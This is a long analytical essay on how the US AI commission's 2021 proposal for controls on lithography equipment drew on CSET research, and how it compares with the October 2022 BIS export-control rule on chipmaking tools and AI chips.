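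In September 2020 BIS warned American suppliers that equipment sold to SMIC might end up in military use, and on 18 December it added the company to the Entity List. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm and below, expressly including EUV technology. It would review applications for all other items case by case.

So the US government had already applied the commission's licensing policy to one company ten weeks before the final report. How much the policy blocked depended on the word "uniquely", because few machines are useful only at 10 nm and below. An etching machine that works on a 7 nm chip will usually work on a 14 nm chip too, and an immersion scanner can print either. A supplier could therefore argue that most of its products belonged in the case-by-case category. EUV scanners fit the strict category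 well, but SMIC already couldn't get one.

The entry also did little to restrict sales of scanners of any kind, because it applied only to goods under US jurisdiction, and most of ASML's and Nikon's machines fell outside it. It mainly affected American deposition, etching and inspection tools, which the commission left for a later stage. This makes the commission's sequence look a little less unfair to the allies, since American toolmakers already faced some restrictions on sales to China's leading chipmaker.

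The commission also chose a different node. SMIC had recently begun making small numbers of 14 nm chips. The 10 nm threshold left that production alone and was meant to stop SMIC from going further. The commission's 16 nm threshold would have covered SMIC's most advanced factory.

### The research behind the proposal

Khan's December 2019 paper contained the core of the commission's plan. He argued that lithography was the main chokepoint in China's supply of AI chips and that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could coordinate controls on EUV and immersion scanners. In an endnote, he suggested replacing the practice of granting licences with "presumptive denial", the phrase the commission later used.

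His market figures explain the choice of countries. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan together had more than 90% of the equipment market. The three largest American firms accounted for 42% of it, ASML for 17.6%, Tokyo Electron for 16.7% and Nikon for about 2%. Nikon was the smallest of the six companies he listed, but 28% of its revenue came from China, nearly twice the proportion at ASML. The figures cover each company's whole business, and Nikon also sells cameras, so they are only a rough guide to how much scanner revenue Nikon stood to lose.

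Khan presented joint controls as an option in 2019 and listed the risks. Toolmakers would lose revenue, at least in the short run. They might move operations to countries without controls, as had happened after the United States restricted satellite exports. China might retaliate. By April 2020 he and Carrick Flynn, a colleague at the Georgetown center, were writing that the three countries "can and should" act.

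Khan and Flynn start from the economics of chip factories. Each new node costs more than the last, so fewer companies can afford to produce chips at it. 94 chipmakers had or planned capacity at 180 nm or finer, but only three at 5 nm. If the world can support only a few leading factories, a subsidised Chinese one will probably displace one elsewhere. SMIC was receiving state support worth more than 40% of its revenue, compared with about 1–3% for TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

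China still depended on imported machines, because its own firms made only about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Khan and Flynn considered what would happen if the three countries refused to sell China the lithography machines needed to make chips at 45 nm and below, along with other equipment that only they and a few partners made. They expected China's existing machines to wear out and its advanced fabs to face closure. Chinese firms' share of world chip capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if capacity is weighted by the number of transistors produced, which counts advanced chips more heavily.

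Khan and Flynn reached those numbers by removing all Chinese capacity at 45 nm and below, assuming that China could neither maintain its imported machines nor build replacements. They gave no date for this outcome. The data also count each factory as if it made only its most advanced chips, including chips it only planned to make. The drop to 0.2% is a reasonable indication of how dependent China was on imported machines, but a weak forecast.

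Khan and Flynn ended their argument by reassuring toolmakers that they would lose little in the long run. They reasoned that the world's demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are located, so if Chinese fabs shrink, fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States will grow and buy the machines instead. This is probably too optimistic. By late 2018, China was the second-largest importer of American chipmaking equipment, ahead of Taiwan, which had more chip capacity. Khan and Flynn thought subsidies might explain the imbalance. But if subsidies were making China buy more machines than market demand justified, some of those sales would disappear for good once China stopped buying.

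Khan and Flynn were also clearer than the commission about repairs. In their scenario, export controls would stop foreign companies from servicing machines already in China. There was a precedent from 2018, when the United States imposed strict controls on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was installing equipment in a new $6 billion fab. American and Dutch toolmakers withdrew their support staff at once, and the company halted operations. In January 2021 Khan recommended controls on technical data as well as machines, partly to prevent foreign firms from repairing equipment China had already imported.

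The same brief, which the commission cites, set out a menu of thresholds and estimated how much Chinese spending on equipment in 2021 would fall under each:

| Threshold | Chinese equipment market affected | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
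| 5 nm and below | $0 | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited |

The commission set its threshold at 16 nm but named immersion scanners, which 28 nm fabs also need, so it was unclear which immersion machines it meant. A policy aimed only at fabs working at 16 nm and below would have affected a market of about $1 billion. Refusing every immersion scanner would also have blocked new 28 nm fabs, and the affected market would have been about seven times as large. These figures cover all chipmaking equipment, not just scanners.

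Khan also estimated that China would need at least ten years to develop a commercial EUV scanner and might never manage it. The commission's blueprint gives no such estimate. By his account, the control on immersion scanners was likely to lose its effect sooner, because Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's scanner maker, planned to introduce an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in the near future. However, he expected that machine to process wafers at less than a third of the speed of the leading commercial machines.

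Others were making parts of the same argument. ITIF (2020), a Washington technology think tank, urged the United States to give up unilateral controls and work with like-minded countries that make chips. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that Khan and Flynn told a Commerce Department advisory committee on 29 July 2020 that the United States should pursue only multilateral controls. The commission had a more direct connection to their work, because one of its 15 members, Jason Matheny, was the founding director of their research center.

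### How the idea moved through the commission's own reports

The commission was interested in chipmaking equipment before Khan's first paper came out. Its November 2019 interim report recommended unilateral and multilateral controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment" (quoted in Abdelhady, *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*). At that stage the commission's target was general, and it was still open to the United States imposing controls alone.

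NSCAI (2020) submitted its second-quarter memo to Congress and the executive branch on 22 July. The memo contains most of the reasoning in the final chapter, including the case for controlling chipmaking equipment ahead of chips, data and algorithms. DLA Piper's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence releases Second Quarterly Report* (2020) summarises the equipment proposal as working with allies to control the supply of specific machines critical to AI. The memo cites a paper by Flynn on export controls for AI, so the commission was already reading the Georgetown group's work.

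A draft executive order and the three-part test for new controls also came out in July. The commission asked officials to consider how quickly a competitor could build a substitute, and a footnote gives Huawei as an example. After the 2019 listing cut its phones off from the Android operating system, Huawei quickly released its own system, HarmonyOS, and a company official said it would not go back to Android even if Washington allowed it.

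In its July memo, the commission was somewhat more open to controlling AI chips than in its final report. It wrote that the government could consider tighter controls on specialised AI chips in the future if they were carefully tailored. It also suggested that officials look at whether to control model weights, the numbers that a trained AI system learns. By March 2021 the commission had settled on certification and reporting for high-end chips.

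In October, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) added subsidies, the other half of the policy. It endorsed the main provisions of the CHIPS for America Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June. It also endorsed the 40% tax credit that the House and Senate had left out when they attached parts of the bill to that year's defence legislation. Tab 4, on protecting and building on American technology, proposed no new equipment control and referred readers to the July recommendations.

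The BCG study that the commission used to support the credit also found that a fab in the United States cost 30% more to build and run over ten years than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Government incentives accounted for 40–70% of the gap, so matching them would still leave an American fab 9–18% more expensive. The problem was urgent because Intel had just delayed its 7 nm chips from 2021 to at least 2022 and was considering paying a foreign firm to make some of its products, which would have left the United States without a domestic manufacturer at the leading edge.

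### What the commission added

Almost every part of the March 2021 proposal has an earlier source.

| Part of the proposal | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| Refusing EUV scanners | Dutch practice since mid-2019 |
| Refusing ArF immersion scanners | Khan, December 2019 |
| Joint action with the Netherlands and Japan | Khan, December 2019 |
| Presumption of denial | Khan, December 2019; SMIC's Entity List entry, December 2020 |
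| Resist processing tools and parts for EUV scanners | Khan, January 2021 |
| 16 nm threshold | Khan, January 2021, as one of four options |
| Atomic layer etching tools, with Japan and the United Kingdom | Khan, January 2021, mainly as a fallback |
| 40% tax credit | CHIPS for America bill, June 2020 |

The most plausibly new part of the proposal was extending controls from EUV to immersion scanners. This was new as government policy, though the idea was already 15 months old.

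The commission, a bipartisan body, took the idea from think-tank papers and gave it official standing by putting it in its report and drafting an order for the President to sign.

Khan had left open whether to control scanners alone or to restrict American tools at the same time. He described controls on scanners alone as simple and precise, but wrote that restricting American tools too would give the United States some "skin in the game" when it invited the Dutch and the Japanese to cooperate. The commission chose to start with scanners and instead offered the allies a share of the sales to new American factories.

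## Did the report influence what the US government did next?

The report probably did influence what the government did next, but mainly through people who had worked on AI and chip policy at the commission or organisations close to it and then took jobs in the White House. The Biden administration later restricted chipmaking equipment and pressed the Dutch government over immersion scanners, much as the commission had advised. That similarity alone is weak evidence of influence, because the administration had started work on equipment controls before the commission published its final report, and some of the officials in charge came from CSET, the Georgetown centre whose papers the commission had used.

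### Reactions in the spring of 2021

Reuters covered the report's export "choke points" for chips. In the Dutch trade press, van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* highlighted the part that mattered most to ASML, the proposed extension of export controls from EUV to immersion scanners. Van Gerven added that the Dutch government was still reviewing the renewal of ASML's EUV licence, and that most people assumed it had shelved the licence indefinitely.

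In Washington, the proposal could be treated as a minor point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*, a think-tank post of 4 March 2021, began with the 40% tax credit and at least $15 billion in factory subsidies. It gave the equipment proposal one sentence, about aligning controls with the Netherlands and Japan, and did not mention scanners. The post urged Congress and the new administration to take up the commission's recommendations, and cited the encouraging precedent of an earlier commission, on cyberspace, which had prompted significant reforms in the previous Congress.

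Two weeks after the report came out, BIS asked for comments on supply-chain risks. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), which represents 98% of the US chip industry by revenue, responded by asking for "targeted controls on semiconductors that avoid broad unilateral restrictions on technologies and vendors". It wanted governments to coordinate through existing forums such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. The commission also preferred joint controls, but it thought Wassenaar was too slow to rely on. The association had no pressing reason to fight the scanner proposal, since ASML and Nikon would have borne most of the direct cost.

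China already had reasons to prepare for tighter restrictions. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that observers expected Xi Jinping to call that week for a five-year plan to make China technologically independent of the West. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought the plan's push for self-sufficiency in chips was partly a response to earlier trade and technology disputes. One more recommendation from an advisory body can't have changed Beijing's thinking much.

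Pressure from Congress also came before the commission's advice. In October 2019 Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to demand faster controls on emerging technologies, complaining that China was "sprinting ahead" while American regulation moved slowly. The commission made its first recommendation on chipmaking equipment a month after McCaul's letter. Abdelhady (2020) mentions the letter in a note in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*.

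### The people who moved to the White House

On 8 March 2021, a week after the final report, CSET announced that Jason Matheny, its founding director and a member of the commission, was joining the White House, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He would be in charge of coordinating technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the staff that advises the president on foreign policy and defence.

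Three less prominent appointments may have mattered more.

| Person | Earlier role | Role in the Biden White House |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Commissioner; founding director of CSET | NSC coordinator for technology and national security; left to head RAND in July 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow at CSET | NSC senior director for technology and national security |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow at CSET | NSC director for technology and national security |
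| Chris McGuire | The commission's director for research and analysis | Science office, then the NSC from 2022 to 2024 |

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives the fullest account of what they did there, drawing on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls who got the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. One former Commerce official said Chhabra's team had taken the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

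The Council on Foreign Relations' biography, *Chris McGuire*, credits McGuire with crafting and implementing all of the administration's semiconductor export controls. Such biographies tend to be generous, and he shared the work with the others, but he certainly had a part in it. Khan covered semiconductors at the NSC, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*, and The Wire China says he helped design the controls. Matheny left before the administration announced them. He moved to RAND, a research organisation, in July 2022, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Jason Matheny*.

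Whether the report influenced the government depends partly on when the group began its work. The Wire China reports that the group had instructions to begin work on equipment controls "as early as the transition", between the November 2020 election and Biden's inauguration on 20 January 2021. They can't all have received those instructions that early. Khan was still a research fellow when he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and CSET announced that testimony alongside its own event on the commission's final report. Chhabra is more likely to have received them then, because the same announcement describes him as a former fellow.

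The instructions, whoever received them, came before the final report but after the commission's July 2020 memo, which had made its main ideas public. Someone on the transition team could have read the memo, Khan's papers, or both.

Khan's move to the NSC makes it harder to credit the commission, because he had already proposed joint controls on immersion scanners in 2019 and, once at the White House, could make the argument to his colleagues directly. McGuire's move is better evidence of the commission's influence, because he had led its research. But he was a career civil servant who had also worked at the State and Defense Departments, and he might have reached the NSC without the commission.

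### From the first Dutch call to the push on immersion scanners

On 16 February 2021, 13 days before the final report, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan phoned Geoffrey van Leeuwen, the Dutch prime minister's adviser on foreign affairs and defence. The official summary, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Emily Horne* (Horne, 2021), refers in general terms to "close cooperation on advanced technologies". US officials later told the Wall Street Journal that Sullivan had raised ASML's sales to China, and that keeping the restrictions on those sales was one of his top priorities. *Biden Also Slows China's Semiconductor Rise* (Kwon) summarised the Journal's story that July.

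Kwon describes the policy as a direct continuation of Trump's. In 2019 Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, told Dutch diplomats that good allies did not sell such equipment to China, and reportedly threatened to cut off the American components in ASML's machines. The Biden administration wanted the same result without the threat. But Sullivan's early request concerned EUV scanners, which the Dutch were already withholding, so it isn't evidence that he had adopted the commission's more ambitious proposal to stop immersion sales too.

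The White House supply-chain review of 8 June 2021 came somewhat closer. Baker McKenzie's *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports Deeper Dive 3* (2021) says the review supported controls on equipment and technology that would help countries of concern make advanced chips. Baker McKenzie's *The White House Announces Key Findings from 100 Day Reviews* (2021) adds that the review recommended working with allies on multilateral controls.

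These are the commission's themes, but in much looser language. WorldECR (2021) quotes a recommendation to make sure that "export controls support policy actions" on national security and foreign policy. An official could agree with that and still let ASML sell immersion scanners to SMIC. The commission, by contrast, had named the machines, the countries, the node and the licensing policy. SEMI, the trade association that had protested against the Huawei rules in 2020, publicly commended the review, so its members evidently did not see it as a serious threat to their Chinese sales. Biden had ordered the review on 24 February, five days before the commission's final report, so it did not begin as a response to the commission.

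On 13 July Sullivan spoke at the commission's technology summit, an obvious place to endorse its advice on scanners. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2021) cited the commission's report for its proposals on attracting foreign talent. On export controls he mentioned only "quieter initiatives" with other countries, which he said would speed up in the months ahead. If The Wire China's account is right, his staff were already preparing equipment controls and he had good reason to be discreet, so his silence on the scanner advice is not much evidence either way.

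During 2021, the officials who had begun with chipmaking equipment added AI chips to the plan and decided to use the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from supplying China. By December the plan was far enough along that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the United States should not do the same to Russia, which was massing troops on Ukraine's border. Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022. Former officials recall that he told his staff to be "surgical" and keep the controls narrow, which the commission would have liked, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally.

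Talks with the Netherlands and Japan went slowly. In mid-2022 the press reported that Washington wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling China the "mainstream technology" used to make a large share of the world's chips, in addition to the machines they were already withholding. AllSides' *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* carries the opening of that report. The technology was immersion lithography, and the commission had recommended stopping these sales more than a year earlier.

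The administration did not wait for an answer, because Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 August, and China responded by sending almost 200 military aircraft towards the island and firing missiles into the surrounding sea. A former official told The Wire China that the reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls but did not cause them, since work on them was already well under way. That month the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. The restriction became public on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*.

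### Sullivan drops the two-generation goal

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Sullivan spoke at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the commission's successor. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan 2022), he recalled appearing before the commission the year before, then rejected one of its main goals. He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" on export controls, under which it needed "to stay only a couple of generations ahead". He said it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced processors and memory chips.

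He presented the old approach as long-standing government policy and did not attribute it to the commission. Chhabra did the same two weeks later in a public conversation, transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said the government had kept to this approach for decades and needed a different one because the strategic environment had changed. So the commission took its two-generation goal from an old rule of thumb, which it applied to chips. The White House gave up that rule 18 months later.

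The two aims lead to different decisions about equipment. A two-generation rule lets China buy better machines each time the leading chipmakers advance, even if no US official has decided that those machines have become harmless. Under Sullivan's aim, officials have no reason to relax the limit, so the gap can widen.

Oddly, this suits the commission's fixed 16 nm threshold better than its own goal did. Sullivan supplied the justification that the threshold had lacked.

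Sullivan also expected more of export controls than the commission, which had hoped only for delay. He pointed to the restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and argued that controls could impose costs on adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". The commission could not have drawn on that example because it had finished its work a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

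### How much was the commission's doing?

The main alternative explanation is that the government was already moving toward these controls and would have adopted them anyway. The Trump administration had kept EUV scanners out of China and put SMIC on the Entity List, and Sullivan continued the EUV policy within a month of taking office. But the commission was also working during those years. Abdelhady interprets its November 2019 interim report to mean that it preferred joint equipment controls with the Netherlands and Japan. If so, the commission had the three-country idea a month before Khan published his paper. The commission could therefore have had an effect before March 2021, though this doesn't show that it did.

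The government had also learned from mistakes in its earlier controls on Huawei. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the first controls, in 2019, had hurt the company far less than officials expected, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. Officials responded with the foreign direct product rule in 2020. Peter Harrell, a former NSC official who helped write the October 2022 rule, told Palmer, in the New York Times Magazine in July 2023, that Huawei had used the notice it received to stockpile chips. He said the lesson was "that you need the element of surprise". The commission's plan would have begun with months of diplomacy, which would have ruled out surprise.

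SMIC's progress is a weaker explanation for the controls as a whole. In June 2021 the White House review still described SMIC as able to make chips only down to 14 nm, and in limited quantities. Reports that it was making 7 nm chips came out in the summer of 2022, after Biden had approved the plan. After the October 2022 rule, CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* still called the claim unverified, but explained that it had caused a stir because people in the industry had assumed 7 nm production required EUV, which SMIC did not have. If SMIC could make 7 nm chips with immersion scanners, withholding EUV was not enough. This may well have strengthened the case for asking the Dutch to stop immersion sales, particularly if American intelligence knew about the chip before the public did. But it can't explain why the White House began work on equipment controls a year and a half earlier.

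At Brookings, Chhabra said it made no sense to restrict a technology that China could copy overnight, or one that a firm in another country would sell instead. He spoke of a "pretty broad consensus" on the importance of chipmaking equipment. His reasoning resembles the commission's test for new controls, which was based on how long a competitor would need to develop a substitute and required coordination with allies. But Chhabra and the commission had both been close to CSET, so a common source could explain the similarity without either having influenced the other.

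One way to separate the two is to look at the choices the commission made for itself, where it departed from CSET's work or added to it. If officials had been following the report, some of these choices should have turned up in the policy. Mostly they didn't:

- The commission wanted agreement on Dutch and Japanese scanners before any new controls on American tools. The administration restricted American tools first and without the allies' agreement.
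- The commission would have let China go on buying the best AI chips. The administration cut off Nvidia's best chips before it had even published the rest of its controls.
- The commission's draft executive order gave the allied talks to the Secretary of State. Sullivan took the lead himself, at least with the Dutch in early 2021.

The sequence of the government's restrictions was closer to Khan's position than to the commission's. In October 2022 Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, explained that the United States had gone first to "show that we had skin in the game" while it talked to its allies. Khan had used the same phrase in January 2021 when he discussed restricting American tools. The phrase is common enough for this to be a coincidence, but Khan was at the NSC when the administration made the decision.

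Participants' public statements suggest that the commission played a modest role. McGuire told The Wire China that he and others outside government "realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain", and that the Trump administration had shown how to use the law to exploit it. Allen called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through the possible policies, but he did not give the commission more credit than CSET. Neither man says that the final report led Biden to approve the controls.

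Without the commission, Chhabra and Khan would probably still have gone to the NSC and proposed equipment controls, and Sullivan would still have called the Dutch about ASML. But the commission may have made their job easier, because officials who wanted to refuse China immersion scanners could say that a bipartisan body created by Congress, not just a think tank, had already endorsed the idea. Such help rarely leaves a record. It may have mattered more to Congress than inside the White House, where several of the people who had argued for the controls were now writing the policy.

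## How closely did the October 2022 rule match the proposal?

The October 2022 rule shared the commission's target, its 16 nm threshold and its presumption of denial. But BIS issued the rule without Dutch or Japanese agreement, and its equipment controls covered mainly American products, so ASML and Nikon could still sell immersion scanners to China. The rule also cut China off from the best AI chips, which the commission would have let China keep buying.

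The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS released it on 7 October, and the equipment controls took effect the same day. The limits on American support for Chinese fabs followed on 12 October and the controls on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. Comments were due by 12 December.

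BIS cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions and declined to use the 2018 law's procedure for emerging and foundational technologies, which includes a comment period. The commission had wanted BIS to hear from outside experts before issuing controls on such technologies.

### Eleven kinds of deposition tool

BIS added one new entry for chipmaking equipment, 3B090, to the Commerce Control List. It describes eleven kinds of deposition tool. Most of the entry concerns the metal contacts and wires that connect transistors. One tool can fill a hole with tungsten or cobalt, leaving no gap, when the hole is less than 40 nm wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide. Another lays down a film of cobalt no more than 10 nm thick on a chip's wiring.

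Anyone exporting these tools, or parts specially designed for them, to China needs a licence, whatever chips the buyer makes. BIS normally lets exporters send some replacement parts without a licence, and it kept that exception for AI chips but not for these tools.

A licensing officer can apply the rule's descriptions of equipment, but could hardly have applied the commission's phrase "high-end SME" (semiconductor manufacturing equipment). However, the descriptions cover deposition, while the commission put lithography first. BIS could restrict deposition tools without allied help because American firms dominate several categories of them.

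### Other machines depended on the factory

For most other equipment, BIS used an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction to a fab in China if the exporter knows that the item will help develop or produce chips there and that the fab makes any of the following:

- logic chips, such as processors, at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
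- NAND, the memory in solid-state drives, with 128 layers or more

A planar transistor lies flat on the silicon, while a non-planar one rises above the surface, usually as a thin fin. Chipmakers moved to fins at about the 16 nm node. This second criterion for logic chips is useful because node names are only labels. A fab could rename its 14 nm process "17 nm", but cutting open one of its chips would still reveal the fins.

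The control applies to the whole fab. If a fab makes 14 nm chips on one line, an American supplier needs a licence to sell it an old etching machine for a different line. CSIS's Gregory Allen concluded that the government was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business.

The rule blocked sales to all of China only for the eleven deposition tools and for machines that were already on the Commerce Control List, such as EUV scanners, although Allen wrote that the United States was blocking advanced chipmaking equipment to the whole country. For other machines, the need for a licence depended on what the buyer's factory made. Exporters could sell most American machines without a licence to a Chinese fab that they knew made only 28 nm chips. If they did not know what a fab made, they needed a licence for any chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology on the list, so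 they could not escape the control by avoiding questions.

BIS also restricted supplies to China's own toolmakers. Exporters needed a licence for any item they knew would be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. The commission had asked for a similar control, but only on parts for EUV machines. BIS's version covered parts for almost any chipmaking machine, including lithography equipment that prints lines just under 2,500 nm wide, which is decades-old technology.

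### American engineers and managers

US export rules normally cover goods, software and technical information. BIS also applied them to people by requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before shipping equipment to an advanced Chinese fab, arranging for someone else to ship it, or servicing it. This requirement holds even if the equipment has no connection to the United States.

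The legal basis was indirect, since the 2018 law lets the government control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. BIS argued that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, for example by being used to model nuclear explosions. It also argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, had made it harder for Americans to tell which work would help the military.

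The restriction on US persons was the only part of the rule that affected most of ASML's scanners. It barred American engineers from servicing an immersion scanner at SMIC's 14 nm fab, though their Dutch colleagues could continue to do so. CSIS cites reports that ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. CSIS also counts at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip firms who were US citizens and might have to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship or residence.

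BIS filled part of a gap in the commission's plan, which had not explicitly asked for any limit on servicing immersion scanners. The effect was much greater for American tools, because the supplier's engineers often work inside the fab and the control on goods also covered spare parts.

### AI chips and supercomputers

BIS set two conditions for restricting a chip, and the chip had to meet both. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its processing score had to be at least 4,800. The score is:

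processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A hypothetical chip that performs 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 5,120. It would need a licence if it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, but not at 400.

The first condition was meant to single out chips made for data centres, where thousands of them work together on one AI model. According to Allen, China could still buy powerful chips designed for individual machines, such as games consoles. But the condition also gave chip designers an obvious way around the rule, which was to slow the connection without changing the processor.

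The supercomputer control covers machines that can reach at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. An exporter needs a licence to supply listed chips or computers for such a machine in China, even if the chips fall well below the limits for AI chips.

BIS used the foreign direct product rule to apply both controls to chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese-made AI chip needed a licence. It also used the rule to restrict foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, mostly chip designers, supercomputing centres and surveillance firms. SMIC was not among them. BIS did not apply the rule to foreign chipmaking machines bound for Chinese fabs in general, so a Dutch scanner needed a licence only if it contained enough American parts.

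BIS expected the rule to produce about 1,700 more licence applications a year, of which about 1,600 would concern chips and computers. It expected 50 for the deposition tools and 25 under the controls on advanced fabs and toolmakers. The figure of 25 looks very low for a control that covers every American item those buyers might need. BIS may have assumed that exporters would not apply for licences it was likely to refuse.

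### An exception for foreign-owned factories

BIS applied a presumption of denial, except for fabs in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or in a country on one of two lists of friendly countries. It would review license applications for those fabs case by case, considering the level of technology, the fab's customers and its plans for complying with the rules.

The exception mattered most to South Korean and Taiwanese firms. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and TSMC makes logic chips there. According to CSIS, all three obtained one-year licences to continue operating, but they saw this as a warning rather than a concession. SK Hynix indicated that it might sell its Chinese memory business.

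The commission had proposed no such exception. It wanted the three governments to refuse exports of scanners "to China", which on a literal reading includes a Samsung factory there. In this respect the commission's plan was stricter than the rule, and South Korea might have opposed the plan as a result. Allen thought the exception would help win South Korea's support.

### The proposal and the rule compared

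| | The commission, March 2021 | BIS, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Stay two chip generations ahead of China | Limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips for military and surveillance uses, with no set lead |
| Machines covered | EUV and ArF immersion scanners, and parts for EUV scanners | Eleven kinds of deposition tool for all of China; any item under US jurisdiction for advanced fabs and Chinese toolmakers |
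| Node threshold | Machines *capable* of making chips at 16 nm and below | Fabs that *do* make logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, with separate limits for memory |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for fabs owned by American or friendly-country firms |
| Role of allies | Joint policy with the Netherlands and Japan | Consultation beforehand, but no commitments |
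| AI chips | Sales continue, with certificates and quarterly reports | Licence required above a performance limit, with a presumption of denial |
| Services by US persons | Not mentioned | Licence required to support advanced fabs |
| Order of steps | Allied scanners first, other tools later if needed | American products and services first, allied scanners left to negotiation |

Both the commission and BIS saw controls on chipmaking equipment as a way to slow China's progress in AI, and both drew the line for logic chips in almost the same place. BIS had set the line for SMIC at 10 nm in 2020, and raising it extended the controls to a process SMIC was already using. Allen described this as a change from keeping China two nodes behind to pushing its industry below the level it had reached. The commission had wanted some of that too, hoping to degrade China's production at nodes just behind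 the leading edge.

The commission's threshold is based on what a machine can do, whereas BIS's is based on what the fab using it makes. A government following the commission's proposal would block the sale of an immersion scanner to any Chinese fab, even one that made only car chips. BIS's threshold spares ordinary chip production, which the commission's probably would not have done, but it depends on suppliers knowing what their customers make and on customers not changing their plans after the machines arrive.

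### Why the rule left out immersion scanners

The text of the new rule explains why immersion scanners remained available. They were still outside the main entry for lithography, which BIS did not amend. They belonged instead to a catch-all entry, 3B991, which covers nearly all other wafer-printing equipment and requires a licence only for destinations such as Iran and North Korea. So even when a scanner was under US jurisdiction, BIS required a licence to send it to China only because of the end-use control. For immersion scanners, the rule produced three outcomes:

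- If the scanner was under US jurisdiction and was going to an advanced fab, or to one whose products the exporter did not know, the exporter needed a licence.
- If it was under US jurisdiction and was going to a fab known to make only older chips, the exporter did not.
- If it was outside US jurisdiction, as most of ASML's and Nikon's scanners were, the exporter needed no American licence for either kind of fab, though Americans could not help an advanced one to install or maintain it.

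Adding immersion scanners to the list would have closed the second gap but not the third, which was far larger. To close the third, BIS would have had to claim jurisdiction over Dutch and Japanese machines, as it had just done for foreign-made chips. It probably didn't do so because it still hoped to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose their own restrictions.

Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee three years after the rule that the United States had built a sound system for controlling equipment from its own companies but had struggled to get allies to match it. His best example of the resulting gap was the immersion scanner. His account also fairly describes the October 2022 rule, in which BIS imposed the controls it could impose alone, although the commission had asked mainly for controls that needed allies' cooperation.

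### AI chips: refusal instead of certificates

The commission had warned against sweeping chip controls, and the rule did not restrict most chips. Allen noted that its performance limits applied to a relatively small part of overall demand. The restricted chips were roughly those the commission had in mind for certificates and reports. The commission and BIS disagreed mainly about what to do with those chips.

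The commission's certificates depended on buyers telling the truth, and Allen gives an example of how that can fail. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but shell companies kept supplying the university with the banned chips, which it used in its newer supercomputers. Allen concluded that the Biden administration had given up trying to separate China's military customers from its commercial ones.

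The Xeon case is only one example, but a shell company that would lie to evade an outright ban would also lie on a certificate under the commission's scheme. The commission had aimed that scheme at human rights abuses. BIS also cited human rights, but put more weight on nuclear weapons, missiles and military planning, for which the commission's scheme would have been too weak.

BIS nevertheless relied on an end-use control for most chipmaking machines. This was partly justified, because a chipmaking machine is much harder to divert than a processor. But a fab can change what it makes, and the rule gave fabs that wanted machines a reason to say they made only older chips.

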